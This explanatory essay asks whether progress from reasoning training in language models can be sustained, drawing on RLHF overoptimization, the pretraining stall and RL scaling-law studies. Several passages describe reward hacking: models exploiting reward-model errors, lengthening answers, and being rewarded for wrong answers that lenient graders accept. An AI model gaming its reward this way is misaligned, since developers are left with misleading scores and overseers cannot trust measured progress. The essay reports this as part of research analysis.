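# Can progress from reasoning training in AI be sustained, or will it run out?

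## What is reasoning training, and what would it mean for its gains to run out?

Reasoning training is a late stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts problems whose results a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct results. It is a form of *reinforcement learning* (RL), which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers also call reasoning training "RL with verifiable rewards".

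The period of reasoning models began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a model named o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. By most accounts, much of the progress in language models since then has come from the kind of training used for o1. People disagree about whether this training can keep producing gains, and part of the disagreement is over what "running out" would mean.

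### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The result is the *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now it trains on prompts paired with good responses, and learns to follow instructions and lay out an answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) follows. People compare answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

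Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, according to the definition in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). For a mathematics problem, the rule compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. A reward model only estimates quality, and a model in training can exploit its errors. This is one kind of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was for. The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoided using reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason, as it explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

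The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes three-part pretraining followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. DeepSeek's R1 went through a small round of SFT, then reasoning training, more SFT, and a final round of RL that mixed rule-based scores with preference scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) justifies that order on the grounds that preference scores are safe to add only once the reasoning skills are solid. DeepSeek also built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reasoning training directly to the base model without SFT. R1-Zero is useful for studying reasoning training because no other stage can explain how it differs from the base model.

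It is unclear whether reasoning training should include ordinary SFT on other models' written-out reasoning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis from a research institute that tracks AI trends, points to models from Nvidia and Microsoft that were trained this way before any RL began. Here the term covers only the RL.

### One step of reasoning training

The best-documented method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used to train R1 and R1-Zero. In RL, the "policy" is the model being trained. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, which differ because it chooses tokens partly at random. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers in all.

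The grader then scores every answer, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. (DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to a set format, which the example below leaves out.) Next comes a comparison within the group. The *advantage* of an answer is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four large positive values and the twelve small negative ones cancel out. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation; dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the square root gives +1.68 and −0.56.)

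Finally, training updates the model. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. This is crude, because a pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. The useful steps stand out only over many answers. To restrain the update, training caps how much it can gain by shifting any answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers new questions, and the process repeats. R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these training steps, using about 5.3 million graded answers.

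The advantages look quite different when the question is easier or harder:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most for the long run. If all sixteen answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Once the model always gets a question right, any further computation spent on it is wasted, so training needs harder questions that the model can still sometimes solve.

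The middle rows are debatable. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, a bias discussed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some researchers would drop the division, though this would give less weight to rare successes on hard questions. The choice may not matter much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of handling the division and found that performance was about the same.

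### Longer thinking and repeated attempts

The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it gives its answer. DeepSeek's grader scored only the final answer and the format, so R1-Zero could write whatever reasoning helped, up to a length limit. Its responses grew steadily longer during training and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

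Longer answers cost more to produce. *Inference compute* is the computation spent when a model is used rather than trained, and reasoning models use a lot of it. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent. He says that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and newer systems, which wrap models in additional software, for days or weeks. Several developers had adopted this heavy use of inference compute by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

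A developer can also use inference compute to make many separate attempts at a problem. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts by o1, its AIME score rose from 74% to 83%. The debate over reasoning training relies heavily on two measures. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

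Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to estimate pass@k reliably. They drew 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated the chance that a random pick of k programs would include a passing one:

pass@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k), averaged over problems

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Had every problem carried the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The gap shows how uneven the chances were: for a sizeable share of the problems they must have been close to zero.

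High pass@k doesn't always help the user. As Chen and colleagues put it, the measure assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks out the right attempt, and a user with sixteen conflicting answers usually has no such oracle. During reasoning training, though, the grader serves as this oracle. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, 56% of groups of sixteen attempts will contain at least one correct answer for it to learn from. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 2% will.

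R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. We can't tell from this increase alone whether the model gained new abilities or became more consistent at what the base model could occasionally do.

### Measuring growth

Growth is *log-linear* when every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a score. Compute is usually measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 30% on a test after 10^22 FLOP of reasoning training and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach 40% at 10^23, 50% at 10^24 and 60% at 10^25. These scores form a straight line on a graph where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 looked roughly like that.

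A straight line of this sort can mislead, because log-linear growth has steeply diminishing returns per dollar from the start. In the example, the last 10 points took a hundred times as much additional compute as the first 10. Compute must keep multiplying to sustain a steady pace of improvement. The line also cannot continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off.

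Two measures of progress across the whole field come up repeatedly. The *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. On the scale used in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

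### Three meanings of "run out"

People who say that reasoning training is running out may mean that *the return on compute is falling*. For example, a tenfold increase in compute that used to add 10 points to a score might now add 6, and later perhaps 3. Training curves are the evidence for or against this. But each curve describes one model and one set of training problems, as the curve from Khatri and colleagues does explicitly. A better base model or a better method starts a new curve, which may climb higher. Faster growth in compute can also hide the falling return for a while. If the return halves to 5 points per tenfold increase, but compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the score still rises by 10 points a year.

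Or they may mean that *the inputs cannot keep growing*, even though the return on them holds up. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had for o1, and released it four months later. Epoch AI argued that growth at that rate could last only until reasoning training took up a large part of the compute available for training models, after which it would have to slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. In the made-up example, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, slowing from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year would cut progress by four-fifths, from 30 points a year to 6, with no change in the curve.

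Besides compute, reasoning training needs problems of suitable difficulty and graders that can score the answers. Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems. But it also said that models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed if better data and algorithms had driven most of the progress so far.

The broadest claim is that *overall measured progress slows*, whatever the cause. Time horizons would take longer to double, and the ECI would gain fewer points a year. The cause could be something other than reasoning training, such as a loss of investment or pretraining that no longer improves the base models. It could also be the measurements. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a flat stretch at that level might reflect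 the tasks more than the models. Conversely, reasoning training could be exhausted without slowing the overall trend if another method took its place. There is a precedent for this, since Epoch AI attributed o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new method and not to a much larger training run.

These claims are easy to confuse, even for people who know the subject well. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL turns additional compute into ability very inefficiently, and that the cheap part of the scale-up was nearly over. One commenter took him to be predicting that AI progress would slow within a few years. Ord replied that he did expect a slowdown, but that his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before. He left readers to judge the other influences, such as funding and AI's contribution to its own development.

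## Did earlier gains from human-feedback training and pretraining run out?

Gains from human-feedback training (RLHF) do level off, and researchers have a good idea why. Pretraining may have delivered smaller gains for a while, but the evidence for a lasting stall was weak at the time and is weaker now. Each method had brought a burst of progress, and by late 2024 many people in the field thought both had stopped producing gains. That belief is part of the reason some people think progress from reasoning training could run out too.

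### What RLHF achieved

Early reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced large gains with relatively little effort. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and RLHF on those rankings produced the InstructGPT models. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

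The extra training took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the requests OpenAI's customers made, RLHF helped more than making the model 100 times larger.

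It's less clear that RLHF made the models more capable. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed much more. The quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI left out free-response questions because a base model that follows instructions badly would have been at a disadvantage. That was fair, but it also excluded questions where a model can work through a problem at length.

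So RLHF mostly made existing ability usable. It hardly improved capability as measured by exams, so there was little gain of that kind to run out later. If RLHF's returns diminished, they did so in how people judged the quality of answers, which researchers went on to measure.

### Why more RLHF stops helping

The weak point is the reward model, which learns from limited and noisy data (Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time). The reward model's errors matter more the longer the language model trains against it.

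Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the true reward changed.

To measure how far training had moved a language model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Take an answer that the trained model writes. Divide the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the starting model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely write. With d as the square root of the KL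 divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting model and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization eats into it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen here only for illustration:

| d | KL divergence (d²) | True reward R(d) |
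|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0.00 |

The reward peaks where the slope, α − β − β log d, equals zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.48 here, where the reward is βd, or 1.79. The model reaches four-fifths of that reward with only a fifth of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak. Beyond the peak it gets worse, and by d = 12.18 it is no better than when training began. Meanwhile the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

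Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is noise. Some answers score highly because the reward model happened to overrate them, so part of every apparent gain is luck. Under their simplest model, noise slows improvement but never reverses it. The reversal, which β captures, probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to longer answers, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping.

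In the formula, a lower β postpones and raises the peak. Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. In the example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak reward from 1.79 to 3.09. A developer can also collect fresh human feedback, covering the distance d in k stages and training a new reward model for each. This adds a term, β d log k, to the formula and makes the highest attainable reward k times as large, assuming that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected the extended formula to fail beyond some number of stages. Even so, the saturation they measured applies to a *fixed* reward model, and a developer who keeps paying for better feedback can postpone it.

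The rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judged quality. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

### Attempts to scale RLHF up

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested whether scaling up RLHF would improve results. They trained over 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters, and varied the number of questions, the number of answers per question and the size of the reward model. Before RLHF, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 across five benchmarks. RLHF with a 32-billion-parameter reward model and 4 answers per question raised the average to 53.5. With 16 answers per question, the average reached 53.6.

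Training on more questions didn't help much either. In runs with more than 200,000 questions, reward rose steadily, but benchmark scores jumped early and then barely changed. Larger models also gained less. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern, though they compared only two sizes. This is partly expected, because a larger model starts with higher scores and has less to learn from a reward model that stays the same size.

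About 60% of the study's data was mathematics and code, the main subjects of reasoning training. Hou and colleagues also trained their reward model on which solutions were correct. They tried GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and got about the same results as with PPO, the older standard. So neither the subject nor the algorithm explains the plateau. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model were the cause. R1-Zero's far larger gains with a rule-based grader are consistent with that, though the comparison isn't controlled because DeepSeek's model was larger and wrote much longer answers.

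The training questions can limit gains from human-feedback training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected questions from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse, and attributed this to a scarcity of good questions.

A more recent test concerns the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

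√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The idea is that preference training resembles picking the best of many random draws. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it, the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of that many.

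This is slower than log-linear growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, so a developer who started with 600 comparisons would need 130 billion.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. Ordinary log-linear growth explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model with RL.

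### The pretraining stall

In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from the leading developers' newest training runs, and claims spread that pretraining had stalled. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet to train on. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, followed by an age of scaling in which companies could make progress by enlarging a known recipe. He said the field was now returning to research, with far bigger computers.

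OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after its largest pretraining run to that point. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed it that May in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). He judged that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the models with the largest known pretraining runs, did not seem much better in kind than models trained with far less compute. He noted that most people blamed a shortage of good data, but that the public evidence also fitted the simpler explanation that additional pretraining on decent data brought little benefit.

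Two models are weak evidence, and both were imperfect tests. GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and Greenblatt thought it had probably received little effective RL because RL is inconvenient on a model of that size. Grok 3 seemed much smaller than the best size for its compute, and xAI's methods were probably behind those of its rivals. No other developer had yet released a model with much more compute than GPT-4, so the apparent stall was partly due to a lack of attempts. Greenblatt left open whether the returns had disappeared or whether GPT-4.5, perhaps the only model with clearly ten times the effective compute, was too small a step to show them.

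In an earlier lull, GPT-4 kept the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Other models overtook it months before o1 appeared, so the lull ended without help from reasoning training. Extrapolating from that year would have led to the wrong conclusion that progress was over. GPT-4's long lead may reflect OpenAI's head start more than a limit on pretraining, since competitors first had to build models of the same class.

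Later evidence also counts against a lasting stall, though most of it comes from the companies. Within months of his May post, Greenblatt added a comment that there were new signs, or at least rumours, that pretraining was still producing substantial gains. He pointed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which seemed to use a newly pretrained model. The presumably smaller Sonnet 4 matched it on some programming benchmarks but was worse in general. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he still thought that pretraining was delivering weaker returns than in the past.

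In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that pretraining was still yielding gains and that RL was now scaling in a similar way. In April 2026, Meta claimed that its new model, Muse Spark, could match the capabilities of its year-old Llama 4 Maverick with about a tenth of the compute.

The men and companies making these claims have a commercial interest in them, and neither claim came with enough data for outsiders to check it. Meta's claim is also about efficiency, not scale. A developer that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result has improved its methods or data, but that doesn't show how much it would gain from a tenfold larger run. Epoch AI had estimated that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given pretraining result about threefold a year. Meta's claimed tenfold cut in one year is much faster, and it may have been catching up with techniques that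 its rivals already used.

Still, better methods have always accounted for much of the progress in pretraining. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that they accounted for most of the previous two years' progress in AI as a whole, and that a new system trained with only GPT-4's compute would therefore not be much worse than o3. The gains from scale alone may well have shrunk around 2024, but the evidence since then does not support the stronger claim that pretraining could bring no further improvement.

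### How far the comparison with reasoning training goes

RLHF looks like a closer precedent than pretraining because it is also reinforcement learning. It saturates because the model learns to exploit errors in the reward, and checkable rewards partly remove this cause. If a program can tell exactly whether an answer is correct, the model has no errors to exploit. In Gao and colleagues' formula, β would be 0 and the true reward would never turn down. Progress would also no longer be limited by the amount of human feedback, because a developer with a reliable grader can score as many new attempts as it has the compute to generate, while RLHF needs people to supply new comparisons.

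That leaves the other quantity in Aouad and colleagues' formula, K. However good the grader, the achievable gain depends on how far training moves the model away from its starting point, and the starting point matters a great deal. Suppose that training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. The best possible model under those rules multiplies the starting model's odds of answering correctly by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.2, the factor is about 148:

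| Chance of a correct answer before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% |

This limit is not fixed, because developers can weaken the penalty and training on one question can help with another. But it does show why a perfect grader alone is not enough. Reasoning training also depends on pretraining, so a real stall in pretraining would eventually slow reasoning training too. Greenblatt suggested after GPT-5 that RL might bring diminishing returns as long as the underlying pretrained model stayed the same.

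Real graders are also imperfect. A set of tests can miss a bug, and a rule that compares final answers will accept a lucky guess. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that, by the same mathematics, a wrong answer that the grader accepts gets exactly the same boost as a right one, so training preserves the starting model's ratio of the two. Training can also make matters worse. In every replication in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a small model trained against a deliberately weakened checker earned less true reward than one trained on exact scores.

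The precedent therefore applies most to tasks with the least reliable graders. There is little reason to expect the early peak that Gao and colleagues found when training on mathematics problems with known answers. But when only another model can judge the output, as with the quality of an essay, reasoning training works much like RLHF and has the same limits.

### A steady trend made of fading methods

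If gains from reasoning training fade, overall progress might still continue, as it did when attention moved from pretraining to RL. Greenblatt made this case in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog. He argued that the existing trend already consisted of advances like the better RL tasks that optimists expected to cause a sudden leap. Each advance looks enormous to the people working on it, but together they produce the usual rate of progress, which would have slowed without them.

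Suppose every new method adds 10 points in its first year, 6 in its second, 3 in its third, 1 in its fourth and nothing after that. If a new method arrives each year, total progress reaches 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20 points a year by the fourth year and stays there indefinitely, even though each method's gains shrink from the start. Someone who studied only one method would see its gains running out and wrongly predict that overall progress was about to stop.

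The example also shows the weakness of relying on new methods. If none arrives one year, the total drops to 10. Even if the next one comes on time, the total rises only to 14, then 17, then 19, before returning to 20. Greenblatt acknowledged that advances could "randomly peter out". He thought a lack of promising new ideas would be a bad sign, because the trend requires a constant supply of them. He also thought the supply had kept up only because the effort going into AI had grown exponentially.

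As evidence, he had noted in his May post that METR's time horizons rose surprisingly smoothly even as more of the gains came from RL. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1. He thought reasoning models had only pushed 2025 somewhat above the trend.

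Smooth progress in the past doesn't guarantee that the next method will arrive on time. The argument doesn't establish how long the flat stretches between methods will be, and GPT-4 stayed in the lead for a year, which shows that a pause can last a while. One reader who broadly agreed with Greenblatt replied that METR's trend was noisy, covered only about two years at its recent pace, and was more likely to slow by 2027 than to speed up. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr counts only about 20 effective data points, too few to distinguish a change in the trend from chance.

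*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* treats base and reasoning capabilities as separate components, much as Greenblatt's picture would suggest, but fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and puts the point of fastest growth in the past. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so a small change in the data can move the estimated point of fastest growth a long way. Forecasters can also expect a trend to level off too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off while the actual rates kept falling.

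So far, the evidence favours those who expected the trend to continue, and some progress has been faster than the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; "SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%. He also made a large revision to his forecast for big programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the kind of work for which reasoning training has the best graders.

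## How does performance grow as more compute goes into reasoning training?

In a single training run, the score on a fixed set of problems climbs slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off short of 100%. This ceiling depends on the model and the training method, and developers have found several ways to raise it. In 2026, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported log-linear gains from reasoning training. Those gains are consistent with a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight.

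### A law for a single run

The most detailed public measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, whose October 2025 study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems from the same collection out of training to use as a test. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and they recorded its average pass rate.

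The pass rate followed this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of the total gain from R0 to A. The exponent B sets how sharply the curve rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times as much if B is 1 and 9 times if B is 2.

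To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the early part of a run, predicted the rest, and then let the run continue. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the first 16,000 of 45,000. In both cases the later scores fell close to the predicted curve. The estimated ceilings were 0.645 for the smaller model and 0.71 for Scout, which overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

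The test was easier than it sounds because both models had already made most of their gains before the predicted stretch began. According to the fitted values, the smaller model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the prediction covered a rise in performance of at most three percentage points. Scout went from 90% of its total gain to 98%, a rise of less than six points. The study shows that the formula describes how a run levels off, but it gives much less evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

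The choice of formula also greatly affected the estimated ceiling. Studies of pretraining usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the smaller model's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas become nearly identical once C is far above Cmid, and the power law did give the right ceiling when fitted only to scores from late in the run.

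### Why a straight stretch does not reveal the ceiling

Take an illustrative run with R0 = 0.20, A = 0.61, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives these pass rates:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.204 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.237 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.168 |
| 100,000 | 0.573 | 0.168 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.606 | 0.033 |

Someone who measured the pass rate at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours would see two equal gains, consistent with log-linear growth. Extending that line would predict a pass rate of 0.74 at a million GPU-hours, but the actual rate would be 0.61 because the next gain is only a fifth as large as each of the previous two.

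Stopping at 10,000 GPU-hours leaves even more room for error. A second run could also start at 0.20 but have a ceiling of 0.80, with B = 0.89 and Cmid = 20,800. Between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the two runs would differ by less than one percentage point, so ordinary measurement noise could easily make them indistinguishable. The second run would reach 0.68 by 100,000 GPU-hours and 0.78 by a million, while the first would reach 0.57 and 0.61.

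Log-linear growth over two or three tenfold increases in compute is good evidence that training is still working at that scale, but weak evidence that the growth will continue through the next tenfold increase. The ceiling can be measured only once growth starts to fall below the log-linear trend, and by then the run has already produced most of its gains.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent much of their compute comparing training methods. They combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then varied the scale of the runs. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Some of their fitted values were:

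| ScaleRL run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same model, batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Same model, answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The larger model had by far the highest performance ceiling. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, so part of the original limit came from cutting the model off too soon.

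Two details of the method made a surprising difference in the first round of comparisons. One was the *loss function*, the formula that turns scored answers into an update of the model. With GRPO and a variant called DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. With CISPO, a newer loss function, the model keeps learning from such a token, but the token's weight is limited. CISPO and another alternative, GSPO, both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO.

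The other detail was numerical precision. To save time, one program writes the answers while another updates the model, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors can seriously distort it. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with no additional training problems or parameters.

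Other choices mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Usually, the program that writes answers and the program that updates the model take turns. Running both continuously reduced idle time and sped up progress. How the method averaged the loss also had little effect on the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues concluded in their conference slides that longer training cannot make up for a method's low ceiling.

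The two kinds of choice are less distinct than the slides suggest. In a second round, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL method and undid one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version now had about the same ceiling, including those with the old loss function and the lower precision. Those two choices had mattered a great deal when the rest of the method was fragile but hardly mattered once it was sound, although the precision fix still helped Scout. So some low ceilings came from correctable faults in the training and were weak evidence of what the model could learn.

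Some methods became unstable before their performance reached any ceiling. A run based on DeepSeek's published method did so after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Instability usually began when 10–15% of answers were hitting the length limit, and performance then fell and did not recover by itself. The formula applies only to stable runs and can't predict whether a run will stay stable.

Small-scale comparisons can also favor a setting that does worse at larger scale. If the runs with shorter and longer answers had both started from a pass rate of 0.20, the fitted curves would put them at 0.58 and 0.40, respectively, after 10,000 GPU-hours, and a developer with that budget would reasonably reject longer answers. But the curves would cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the longer answers would be ahead by 0.64 to 0.61.

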